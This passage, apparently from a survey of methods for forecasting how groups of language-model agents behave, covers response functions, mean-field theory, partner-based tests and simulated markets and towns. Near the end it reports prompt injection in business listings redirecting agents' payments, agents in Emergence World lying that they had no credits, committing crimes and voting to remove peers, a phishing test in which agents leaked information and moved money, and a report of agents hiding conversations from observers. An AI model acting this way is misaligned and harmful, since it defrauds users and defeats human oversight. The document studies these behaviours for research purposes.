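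Mammadli and colleagues also tested programs that switch between models during play. A simple one that used Thompson sampling on each model's past results had the best combination of payoff and cost among these programs, but it did not beat the best single model. Such programs add strategies to a forecaster's payoff table, because a counterparty may change its model between rounds.

### One model advising many agents

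An empirical game needs a list of players, and the obvious list may be wrong. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) considers AI providers that each advise many clients, who meet one another at random. If a provider chooses its advice to maximise its clients' total payoff, the real players are the providers rather than the clients.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get −2 each and two defectors get −4 each. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −5. Clients who chose for themselves would all defect and get −4. Now suppose one provider advises 90% of the clients and another advises 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect. Clients of the large provider average

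0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3,

and clients of the small one average

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

The large provider accepts this because its clients mostly meet one another. With these payoffs, when a provider's rival advises defection, advising all its own clients to cooperate is the provider's best choice only if it has more than half of the clients.

A large provider is at a disadvantage in this game but has an advantage in one that rewards agents for siding with the majority. In a third game, a medium-sized provider does best. An analyst therefore needs to know who advises whom and what the game is. Shared advice changes the equilibria only if a provider may be advising more than one side of the same interaction. A model used only by buyers, for example, would not change them.

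If the providers interact repeatedly and care enough about the future, almost any outcome is approximately an equilibrium, as long as each provider gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. Equilibrium analysis therefore rules out very few outcomes.

Shaki and colleagues present this as theory about a possible future. They assume that clients follow advice faithfully, and note that developers typically optimise today's models to help each user individually. If that remains true, it is reasonable to treat the clients as separate players, although their choices may still be correlated.

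### Whether equilibrium is the right forecast

An analyst can make a simulator produce almost any outcome by assuming suitable strategies. Wellman and colleagues value game theory because it narrows these to outcomes that rational agents might reach, which is the reason to forecast an equilibrium. Such a forecast is most plausible when the people who deploy agents compare results and revise their strategies, since they will tend to drop a strategy once they know of a better one.

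Equilibria are also useful for comparing rules. In one trading tournament, agents bought far too many parts. Researchers examined whether higher storage charges would stop this by solving an empirical game for each charge. Higher charges reduced the purchases, but no reasonable charge solved the problem. Such a comparison can be informative even if agents never settle exactly at the equilibrium.

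Language models may not reach an equilibrium by reasoning. In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had 50 GPT-5 agents choose whether to take part in an activity. An agent's payoff from taking part was its private value, between 0 and 49, plus β for each participant, minus a price. In equilibrium, all the agents expect the same number of participants and that many take part, as with the self-consistent forecasts in the previous section.

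In a smaller example, six scholars decide whether to attend a conference. Their private values are 1 to 6, an attendee gains β = 0.5 for each other attendee, and the price is 4.4. The four scholars with the highest values attend. The scholar with value 3 gains 3 + 0.5 × 3 − 4.4 = 0.1, while the one with value 2 would lose 0.4 by joining them.

Liu and colleagues asked the 50 agents how many participants they expected at each of six prices. The agents expected too few at low prices and too many at high ones. Their typical error was 6.7 participants when β was 0.25 and 14.0 when it was 0.75.

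A simple calculation gives a similar pattern. Suppose an agent first guesses that half the group, or 25, will take part, then works out how many would want to join if that were true. This step multiplies the error of the first guess by β. Across the six prices, the typical error would be 4.3 participants for the lower β and 12.8 for the higher one, with estimates too low at low prices and too high at high prices. Repeating the step would lead to the equilibrium. The match doesn't prove that the agents reasoned this way, but it suggests that a forecaster should ask how many steps of reasoning agents take, instead of assuming that they reason all the way to the equilibrium.

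Showing the agents more of the earlier rounds helped most when prices moved steadily. With β at 0.75 and rising prices, a longer record cut the typical error from 11.1 to 5.2. When prices jumped up and down before settling, the error fell only from 18.7 to 13.9. The experiment measured what agents said they expected. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may come closer to equilibrium.

In *A Predictive Theory of Games*, Wolpert (2018) objects in principle to forecasting that agents are at an equilibrium, because this gives every other set of strategies a probability of zero. At the queues, the equilibria without randomising have 59 or 60 agents at A, so such a forecast would treat 58 as impossible. Scientists who predict a physical system from partial information give a probability to each possible outcome, and Wolpert sees no reason to treat a game differently. Wolpert therefore calculates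 a probability distribution over all combinations of strategies the agents might be using.

The most probable combination is often close to a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected payoff). Here β is the intensity of choice from the learning rule. For the queues, this equilibrium gives the resting points of the agents without memory, such as 53 agents at A when β = 0.2. The approximation generally improves as the number of agents grows.

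On this view, a forecaster who must name one outcome should choose it according to how much each possible error matters. In the first section's example, a hundred copies all go to queue A with a probability of 0.596 and otherwise all go to queue B. Forecasting that about 60 will go to A gives the smallest expected squared error, even though that outcome never happens, while 100 is the forecast most likely to be exactly right. Both forecasts come from the same distribution, and which one is better depends on what the forecast is for.

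The hard part is getting the distribution. Wolpert starts from a prior that favours more random strategies, to avoid assuming more than the available information supports, and acknowledges that a badly chosen prior can give bad results. A forecaster who knows that a hundred agents run on the same model has to build that into the prior, because the game's rules and payoffs do not include it. Otherwise the distribution will give almost no probability to the outcomes in which all the agents choose alike.

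## Computing a group's behaviour from tests of one agent

A forecaster who can query the model behind a group of agents can measure part of the distribution that Wolpert's approach requires. The forecaster describes a situation to the model, records its choice, and repeats this many times to estimate the probability of each choice. These estimates, made for every situation an agent may face, form a *response function*. The method rarely works with people, who remember earlier questions and may behave differently in a laboratory. A language model without memory should give each answer with the same probability whenever it receives the same prompt.

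The forecaster can then simulate the group with little computation by replacing each call to the model with a random draw from the measured probabilities. The forecaster can instead use *mean-field theory*, which computes a group's behaviour by assuming that each member responds to averages over the others. Unlike an empirical game, neither method needs payoffs or assumes that the agents choose best responses.

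### How agents respond to their contacts

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) applies both methods to posts spreading through a simulated social network. Each of the 1,000 agents ran on mistral:7b, a small open model. Each cascade began when a random fraction of the agents, the *seeds*, shared a post. Each other agent saw the post once one of its contacts shared it. The agent's prompt contained an instruction to act as a user who tries to maximise engagement, and the number of peers it followed who supported the post. The agent answered yes or no to sharing it. An agent that declined decided again whenever another contact shared the post, with no memory of having declined. The cascade ended when a round added no new sharers.

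The response function in this case is

f(m, k) = the probability that an agent shares at one exposure, when m of its k contacts have shared.

Baumann and Starnini estimated it from 200 queries for each combination of m and k, with k up to 155. They did this for four posts, one saying that migration must be limited, one that migration must be stopped, one that the police should be defunded, and one that everybody should have the right to own a gun.

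These agents responded to both the number and the fraction of their contacts who had shared a post, whereas classic models of how behaviour spreads assume that people respond to only one of the two. At the same fraction, an agent's probability of sharing was at most 0.01 when 2 of 10 contacts had shared, but between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Agents with more contacts also needed more of them to share first. Those with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once 6 or 7 had done so, while those with 152 needed about 12 to 18.

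Which post they saw made the most difference to agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it with probability 0.82 if it was the gun post and 0.23 or less if it was any of the others.

### From one agent's answers to a tipping point

Because an agent decides again each time another contact shares, f(m, k) is not yet the chance that it ends up sharing. That chance is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

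F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

For example, if an agent shares with probability 0.2 after the first contact and 0.5 after the second, F is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

A simplified case shows how mean-field theory turns such a response into a forecast. Suppose every agent in a large random network has four contacts and shares as soon as two of them have. Let s be the fraction of seeds and q the probability that a given contact of an agent has shared before the agent does. That contact has three other contacts, and the probability that at least two of them have shared is 3q² − 2q³. So q must satisfy

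q = s + (1 − s) × (3q² − 2q³).

The cascade stops at the smallest solution. If 10% of the agents are seeds, q is 1/6 and about 22% of the agents end up sharing. If more than one ninth (about 11%) are seeds, the only solution is q = 1, so everyone shares.

Suppose a forecaster has tested only agents with 50 contacts and found that they share a post after 10 of those contacts have. If the forecaster takes the threshold to be a fifth of an agent's contacts, they will predict that an agent with four contacts shares after one of them does, and that any seed, however small, reaches everyone. If they take it to be ten contacts, they will predict that an agent with four never shares and that the post never spreads. Both forecasts miss the tipping point at 11%.

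Baumann and Starnini found the same thing when they gave every agent the response they had measured at 155 contacts. They predicted a large cascade for every post and network from the smallest seed they considered, 0.5% of the agents, when they applied the response as a fraction, but almost no spread when they applied it as a number.

For the correct forecast, they used the full response and averaged the calculation over agents with different numbers of contacts. They compared it with a forecast from an *averaged response*, which depends only on the fraction of contacts who have shared. The averaged response is the mean of the measured curves over all the numbers of contacts that occur in a network. The next table gives the predicted tipping point for each network, which is the seed fraction at which at least half the agents end up sharing. Two of the networks are random, with an average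 of two or five contacts per agent. In the third, most agents have three to five contacts but a few hubs have many more. The last column shows how far the averaged response shifts the predicted final fraction of agents who share, on average over seed fractions from 0.5% to 30%.

| Post | Tipping point, 2 contacts on average | Tipping point, 5 contacts on average | Tipping point, network with hubs | Error of averaged response, network with hubs |
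|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% | 19 points |
| Stop migration | none up to 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% | 36 points |
| Defund the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% | 30 points |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 15 points |

Baumann and Starnini then ran the populations with the live model, usually running 100 cascades at each of 12 seed fractions. The four posts tipped at between 5.9% and 20.6% on the random network with five contacts, and at between 5.6% and 14.7% on the network with hubs. Both ranges are close to the predictions from the full response. The averaged response predicted tipping points of 1% or lower for every post on the network with hubs. These predictions were too low because agents with at least ten contacts share at lower fractions and account for 94% of the average, but make up only 11% of the population.

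Weighting the average by how many agents have each number of contacts reduces the error, but removes it only if all agents have the same number of contacts. There is no standard correction, because the error can be in either direction. For the gun post on the sparsest network, if one of an agent's three contacts shares the post, the averaged response puts the agent's probability of sharing it at 0.45 instead of 0.82. The calculation therefore fails to predict a cascade that reaches most of the population.

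The full response predicts well partly because of how the experiment is designed. The agents see only the post, m and k, and the live runs use the same prompt as the measurements, so a good estimate of f has to reproduce their decisions. Even so, the police post spread slightly earlier than predicted. The forecast fails badly when it leaves out a single number from the prompt, and that failure is more informative than the full response's success.

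Once a forecaster has the full response, forecasts for other networks need no more queries, provided the measurements cover the numbers of contacts that occur there. But the measurements took about two million queries per post, and the total grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. Covering every number up to 1,000 would take about 100 million. Nobody knows yet whether forecasters can safely interpolate between fewer measurements.

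### Following the majority

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) measured a simpler response. Each agent in a group backs one of two options with arbitrary names. One agent at a time sees a list of the others' choices and chooses again, with no memory. Let x be the share of the group backing the first option minus the share backing the second. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

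P(x) = ½ × [tanh(βx) + 1].

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the learning rule for two actions, and a larger β again means a sharper response. In the mean-field calculation, the group settles where x = tanh(βx). If β is 1 or less, the only solution is an even split. At β = 1.5, the group settles near a 93–7 split. Complete agreement in a reasonable time requires β above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

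For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so a value measured in a small group overstates how well a large one will agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agents could agree in groups of up to about 30 when running on Llama 3 70B, about 80 on GPT-4o and about 1,000 on GPT-4 Turbo. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the estimates are weak evidence about current ones. Both this experiment and the one on sharing posts suggest that the forecaster must measure the response at the group size where the agents will act.

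### Shared conventions and committed minorities

When agents have a memory, the response function must also cover the histories they might remember. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied agents that meet in pairs and try to name the same word. Groups settled on a shared word without central direction. They could favour a particular word even when agents tested before their first meeting showed no preference, because the group's preference came from how agents responded to the histories that built up during play.

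Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured an agent's response to every possible history. Their agents choose between two words and remember their last five meetings, so there are 1,365 possible memories, including those with fewer than five meetings. For each memory, the researchers read off the model's probability for each word, so they did not have to repeat the query hundreds of times. Simulations based on these probabilities closely matched groups that ran on the live models.

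Four models had nearly identical initial preferences between the words "her" and "his". Yet groups of 24 agents running on Qwen or Phi models leaned towards "her", and those on GPT-4o or Llama towards "his". Larger groups were more predictable. For one pair of words, GPT-4o's favoured word won 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs as the population grew. Above a certain size, the same word won every run in which the group reached agreement. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A small pilot can therefore mislead a developer about how a large deployment will behave.

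A settled convention can still change if some agents are *committed*, meaning they always use another word. In the experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model. This share also depends on which word the committed agents promote. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used mean-field theory to calculate it for every ordered pair in a set of eight emotion words. In a population running on one DeepSeek model, 3% were enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%.

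A committed group too small to replace a convention directly may still be able to replace it in two steps. Suppose that replacing word A with word B takes a committed group of 50% of the agents, but replacing A with C takes 10% and then replacing C with B takes 20%. A group of 20% can reach B by promoting C first. Fewer than 10% of the two-step routes needed a smaller total share of committed agents than the direct change. Making a third word available, even if no agent promoted it, could also raise or lower the share needed. Forecasting whether a convention will last therefore requires knowing all the alternatives to it, not only the obvious rival.

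These calculations work when every agent runs on the same known model, has a short memory or none, receives a fixed prompt, and belongs to a network whose structure the forecaster knows. Researchers have tested removing some of these conditions, but mostly one at a time and in simulation.

### If the network is unknown

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the measured responses for pairs of words to simulate up to 100,000 agents on different networks. They assumed that an agent's response does not depend on its place in the network. This assumption is more plausible here than for the shared posts, because the prompt does not mention how many contacts an agent has.

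The winning word differed between networks in only 2 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement. In one of these, 10,000 GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" rather than "he" when any two could meet, but settled on "he" in 95% of runs when each had four fixed contacts.

Forecasts of stability depended much more on the network. In a network with hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when their positions were random, and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. A forecaster who knows the number of committed agents but not their positions may be unable to tell whether the convention will survive.

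Even knowing how many contacts each agent has may not be enough to predict the group's behaviour. For the words "young" and "old", large groups of Llama agents never agreed when any two could meet, but always agreed when each had four fixed contacts. When Passaro and colleagues kept four contacts per agent but reshuffled them before every meeting, the groups again failed to agree. Agreement depended on neighbours meeting repeatedly and influencing each other's memories, which a calculation based only on averages leaves out.

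Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, suggests looking at what the agents see to judge whether averages are enough. If all agents see the same figure, such as an inflation rate, replacing them with one average agent causes an error that shrinks with the square root of their number. If they see different figures, the error may stop shrinking. Suppose agents buy only when the price they see is below 5. If half see 4 and half see 7, half of them buy, but an average agent would see 5.5 and not buy. In a simulated economy based on a DeepSeek model's decisions about whether to work, the error from using an average agent stayed at about 0.018, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether there were 100 agents or 3,200.

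### If agents remember more

With two words, an agent that remembers its last H meetings has (4^(H+1) − 1)/3 possible memories. Five meetings give 1,365 memories, ten about 1.4 million, and twenty about 1.5 trillion. No one can measure the agent's response to each of that many memories, and an agent that keeps written notes has far more. A forecaster would have to group similar memories together. Whether this shorter list would still predict the group's behaviour is untested, because the tests so far used memories short enough to list in full.

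Memory also breaks the formula for repeated exposure, which treats each decision as independent. Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.5 at each of three exposures. The formula gives it a 0.875 chance of sharing at least once. But if it remembers its first answer and sticks to it, the chance is 0.5. Baumann and Starnini identified this problem but did not test agents with memory.

### If prompts and personas vary

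The four posts show that changing the content can change the forecast, but Baumann and Starnini did not check whether rewording the posts would change their results. De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions of their prompt and found little change for the most capable models, but some for the weaker ones. The names of the options could matter more. When they were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the S-shaped curve no longer fitted.

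In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) dropped the fixed prompt and formed groups of 32 agents with different personas or areas of expertise. Each group discussed a maths problem or a political statement for eight rounds, with each agent receiving written messages from contacts labelled friendly or unfriendly. The researchers fitted a formula to observations of thousands of groups, rather than to tests of single agents. In the formula, the probability that an agent holds an opinion depends on its contacts' current opinions and its persona's leaning on the question.

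On new questions, the formula scored 75% to 86% when predicting one round ahead, but only 61% to 77% when predicting all eight rounds from the initial opinions. Guessing scores 50%, because the measure gives equal weight to agents that change their minds and agents that do not. Assuming that no agent changes its mind scored 53% to 65% on the eight-round task, so for some models the formula added little.

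The formula did better at predicting the overall mix of outcomes. El and colleagues sorted the groups by how they ended, for example with the first majority still in place or overturned. The predicted share of groups with each ending was off by about 3 percentage points on average for maths problems and 5 for political statements. Identical groups often ended differently when the researchers ran them again, so even a perfect formula could have predicted only how often each ending would occur, not how each group would end.

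### If several models are present

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models in pairs. One model classified a text, saw a second model's opposing answer and explanation, and then classified the text again. A model's consistency when answering alone was a poor predictor of how likely it was to keep its answer after seeing the other model's. In a sarcasm test, Gemma 27B gave the same answer every time for 99.95% of texts, yet it was among the models most likely to change their answers.

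How easily a model was influenced also depended on its partner. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model was 17% to 79% less easily influenced by other models than by a copy of itself, depending on the task. Llama 70B was 13% to 27% more easily influenced by other models than by its copy. A response function measured among copies may therefore be wrong for a mixed group. Ten models could require 100 response functions, one for each combination of listener and speaker. Fewer might be enough, because Laustsen and colleagues found that the result depended more on the listener than on the speaker. But they studied only single exchanges between two agents, so applying this to groups is a guess.

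El and colleagues tested a mixed group, with 32 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their formula scored 80% to 82% when predicting one round ahead and 67% to 70% when predicting from the initial opinions, about as well as for groups with one model. A simple formula can therefore describe a mixed group once researchers have data on how its members interact, but this result doesn't show that testing the two models separately would have been enough.

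A developer who wants to forecast the behaviour of other companies' agents may be able to query the same public models, but not with the private instructions, tools and records that those agents use. Trying a range of plausible instructions would give a range of forecasts, which may be close together or may fall on both sides of a tipping point.

All of these studies also keep the agents' models and instructions fixed during a run. The response function covers an agent's current reactions, such as sharing a post because others have, but not an owner's decision to replace the agent or rewrite its instructions after seeing the result.

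## Testing with stand-in partners and simulated markets

A developer that cannot query other companies' agents can build substitutes and test its own agent with them. The results are a useful forecast only if the agent would do about as well with the real agents. This condition can fail badly. Littman's soccer program, for example, won almost every game against its training opponent but none against an opponent that had learned to beat it.

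### Partners the agent has never met

Researchers call cooperation with unfamiliar partners *ad hoc teamwork*. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, proposed a way to compare two agents as teammates. The tester collects a pool of possible teammates, draws a random task and a random team that is reasonably good at it, and removes one member. The two agents take the empty place in turn, and the tester records the team's score with each. After many repetitions, the agent whose teams scored more in total is the better teammate.

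The game between Ann and Bob shows why the test partners have to be new to the agent. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and an agent takes Ann's place after training only with partners that always choose left. It has learned to choose up every time, which earns 10 points with those partners and none with a partner that always chooses right. Another agent starts with up and then plays whatever would have matched its partner's last move. It earns 10 points with the familiar partners and 9 with the new one. Both agents have perfect scores in training, so only a test with an unfamiliar partner can distinguish them.

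In *Making friends on the fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2017) built a more capable version of the second agent. Their program keeps what it has learned about past teammates and uses a new teammate's moves to work out which past teammate it most resembles. They tested it with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a game where agents surround a moving target, and with seven in simulated soccer. Independent developers had written the teams, and the program still adapted quickly. The method only works if new teammates resemble old ones, which is a practical counterpart of the grain of truth. The teammates in these tests did, although nobody had designed them to. But they also all had the same goal, which agents that buy, sell or compete for a table often don't.

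DeepMind's *Melting Pot* (Leibo and colleagues, 2021) is a test suite covering games in which players' interests partly conflict. A developer trains agents in a small game world, such as one where they harvest a shared resource. The tester then mixes some of them with a *background population* of agents that DeepMind trained separately and that the developer's agents have never met. DeepMind gave some background agents extra rewards for particular habits, which produced varied partners without anyone programming each one by hand. The suite began with more than 80 test scenarios, which differ in whether the tested agents are the majority or a small minority.

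Melting Pot's score is the average reward of the tested agents alone. An agent that takes advantage of its partners can therefore do well, but would lose points in a test that scored the whole team. Leibo and colleagues tried several standard training methods and found weaknesses that the agents' training scores had not revealed.

The 2024 Concordia contest applied the same design to language-model agents. In Concordia, another DeepMind system, agents describe in words what they try to do, and a program called the game master determines what happens. Entrants submitted agents, and the organisers scored how well the agents achieved gains in unfamiliar situations that ranged from haggling to organising collective action. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents fell well short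 of reliable cooperation, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The scores are weak evidence about current agents because the models date from 2024.

The results of all these tests depend on which partners are in the pool. Keeping partners hidden stops a developer from tuning an agent to them, but it doesn't make them resemble the agents that the developer's customers will meet.

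### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a whole market instead of a single encounter. In this Microsoft system, assistant agents shop on behalf of customers and service agents represent businesses. An assistant searches a directory, exchanges messages with businesses, receives offers and pays for one. The larger market had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

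Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The value of a purchase to the customer is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, V is twice the average price of the items, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. If a meal costs 11 dollars on average, a suitable one at 10 dollars is worth 22 − 10 = 12 dollars to the customer. An unsuitable one at 8 dollars is a loss of 8. An assistant therefore has to find out about the extras before it pays, and usually has to ask.

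When the assistants received the three best-matching businesses at the start, those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total value for customers. All the models did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred also reduced the total value to customers, by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better as a result.

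The order of responses mattered more than anything else Bansal and colleagues measured. Assistants accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but the smallest gap was 4.5-fold, with GPT-4.1 choosing the first contractor to respond 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Accepting the first offer harms the customer only when a later one is better. Bansal and colleagues suspect this happens when search results are long, because the assistant contacts more unsuitable businesses and then accepts an early, poor offer.

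Other weaknesses depended on the model. A business's position in the search results made almost no difference to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but one small Qwen model chose the third of three identical businesses 57% of the time in one market and 67% in the other. When businesses put false instructions to shopping agents in their descriptions, the instructions often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models but had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5. To forecast its sales, a seller therefore needs to know which models its customers' assistants run on.

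None of the agents in this market learned from experience, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose three businesses make equally good offers, and assistants accept the first offer 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. A business that always responds first gets 80% of the sales instead of a third, so it has reason to buy faster servers. Once its rivals have done the same, each gets a third of the sales again but has paid for the servers. The simulation can show the incentive to be fast, but not how far businesses would go to outpace each other, or whether the assistants' developers would stop them by making their agents wait for more offers.

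### Simulated societies

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and much less structured simulation. Ten agents with different roles shared a virtual town with more than 40 locations and live news and weather. They had over 120 tools for actions such as sending messages, paying one another and proposing laws. An agent died if it ran out of energy or the others voted to remove it. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

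Five copies of the town started from the same conditions and ran for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture of the four models. The table combines counts by Akkil and colleagues with press figures for crimes in two of the towns. The Grok total comes from Fortune (2026), and the Gemini total comes from a newsletter, aigovernancelead's *Emergence World*.

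| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | few | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 | 15 |

In most of the deceptions, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down, when the town's accounts showed that it had some. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions, even excluding 11 more that its agents made as part of declared experiments, so its safety ranking depends on whether one counts crimes or deceptions.

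The results also depend on how one counts. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to search the logs for deception, then checked its findings against the records. Of the 28 cases it flagged in the mixed town, the records confirmed 12, ruled out 7, and were inconclusive on 9. Some of the false alarms were true reports of another agent's theft or arson. heise's *Research simulation* gives a total of more than 350 crimes in the mixed town, compared with 237 in the paper's breakdown by agent. The two figures may come from different runs or different definitions.

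The mixed town can be used to check forecasts based on separate tests. If each model's agents had committed crimes at the same rate per action as in their own town, there would have been about 390 crimes, roughly 105 of them by agents running on Grok. There were 237, and the Grok agents committed 10. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more law-abiding agents restrained the Grok agents. That is plausible, but the comparison involves three Grok agents in one run, and their higher rate comes from a town that lasted only four days. The Claude agents' crime rate rose from zero, which Akkil and colleagues present as influence in the other direction, but the two Claude agents committed only three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent.

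Agents on the same model also differed widely. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 crimes and the third committed 3. A forecaster who knew only which model each agent ran on could have known which agents to watch, but not which of them would commit most of the crimes.

Critics question how far results from such a town apply elsewhere. *The World that deleted itself*, by reamby, argues that news reports treated the outcomes as facts about the models, when the outcomes also reflect the designers' idea of a working society. For example, giving agents a tool for burning down buildings makes arson possible and easy to count, and few office systems have an equivalent. Akkil and colleagues do not claim to rank the models. They chose cheaper versions of each model, report one representative run per town, and call their measures imperfect.

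Emergence, the company behind the study, also has an interest in the result. It builds agent systems for businesses, according to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the findings to argue that agents need a separate safety layer based on mathematical proof. But the study compared models, not towns with and without such a layer, so it offers no direct evidence that one would have prevented the crimes.

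*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a second study, which Emergence released in September 2026. The study ran for 16 days and included staged shocks such as phishing and misinformation. According to 24tv.ua's *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів*, seven towns used one model each and an eighth used a mixture. In the phishing test, malicious instructions led a group of ten agents to leak information, transfer money and draw in other agents, and the episode ended with the simulated central bank being burned.

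The new study used stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so it is a rough test of how well the first study's results predict those of later models. The Grok town again collapsed on day four. *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a Bulgarian report, attributes this to agents that failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. All the other towns lasted more than two weeks, including the GPT town, whose counterpart in the first study had died out. Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο* reports that the more capable models behaved more deviously and that the most advanced were the hardest to understand. Nitta had expected more capable models to be safer. Results for one version of a model may therefore poorly predict results for the next, even in the same simulator.

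### Partners that respond to the agent under test

Trivedi and colleagues describe an evaluation as a pair (D, μ). D is the distribution of interactions in which the tester observes the agent, and μ is the rule that turns the agent's behaviour into a score. An evaluation is *static* if the tester fixes D without regard to the agent's strategy π. It is *dynamic* if the counterparties change their strategies in response to π, so that D becomes D_π.

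A test can react to an agent's moves and still be static. A background agent in Melting Pot may retaliate when another agent harms it, but it follows the same retaliation rule no matter which agents it meets or how often. The businesses in Magentic Marketplace answer every question they receive, but none of them learns that responding faster wins more sales. Adding more partners or tasks to either test would broaden D without making it depend on π.

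In the earlier example of an internet provider, a static test based on the provider's records gives an expected saving of 20 dollars for an agent that asks for 40 dollars, and 12.50 dollars for one that asks for 25 dollars. Once the provider responds by granting fewer of the larger requests, the savings fall to 4 dollars and 6.25 dollars, so the agent that did better in the static test now saves less than the other.

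A dynamic test needs an assumption about how the counterparties adapt, and its result can be just as sensitive to that assumption. If the provider lowered the share it grants by half a percentage point per dollar requested, instead of the full point in that example, the bolder agent would save 12 dollars and the other about 9.40, so the bolder agent would be the better choice after all. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want testers to calibrate this assumption against real deployments. They also ask testers to state how many levels of "what the other expects me to do" the counterparties consider, and which kind of equilibrium the score is meant to reflect. Scores must also be comparable across runs, systems and groups of counterparties.

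They conclude that no existing method meets all these requirements together. This is a fairly severe judgment of their own field, since Leibo and Alexander Vezhnevets, who led the work on Melting Pot and Concordia, co-wrote the paper. They consider such testbeds a step forward because they let an agent interact with a population. In tests for dangerous capabilities, by contrast, the other parties usually follow a script.

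### From a simulated result to a forecast

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, calls a test valid if it measures what it claims to measure, gives consistent results, agrees with real outcomes, and produces findings that make sense in theory and are useful in practice. Reid and colleagues think no single method can achieve this for language-model agents yet. They recommend combining simulations with records of real use, comparisons against a baseline and deliberate attempts to cause failures, while exposing the system to real consequences in stages.

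Their guide assumes that one organisation controls every agent. In their 2026 study, Reid and colleagues also consider systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The first quality is hardest to achieve in open environments, because testers there can't list the agents they need to imitate.

If a developer knows the types of partner its agent will meet but not their proportions, it can at least report results for each type. Suppose an agent completes 95% of deals with one type and 40% with another. If nine in ten test partners are of the first type, the overall success rate is 89.5%. If customers turn out to meet the two types equally often, the developer can recalculate the rate as 67.5% without new tests. This calculation assumes that each type behaves the same whoever else is present. In the mixed town of Emergence World,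 a prediction based on that assumption was about ten times the actual number of crimes by Grok agents.

A test must also last long enough for the relevant behaviour to appear. It is too soon to tell whether early records could serve as a warning, as Akkil and colleagues hope. They observed that their towns had clearly diverged within the first week, but they noticed this after they knew how each town had ended, and one town had already died out by day four. In the mixed town, crimes rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so extending the early trend would have greatly overestimated the total. A fair trial would fix a forecasting rule using some runs and apply it to others.

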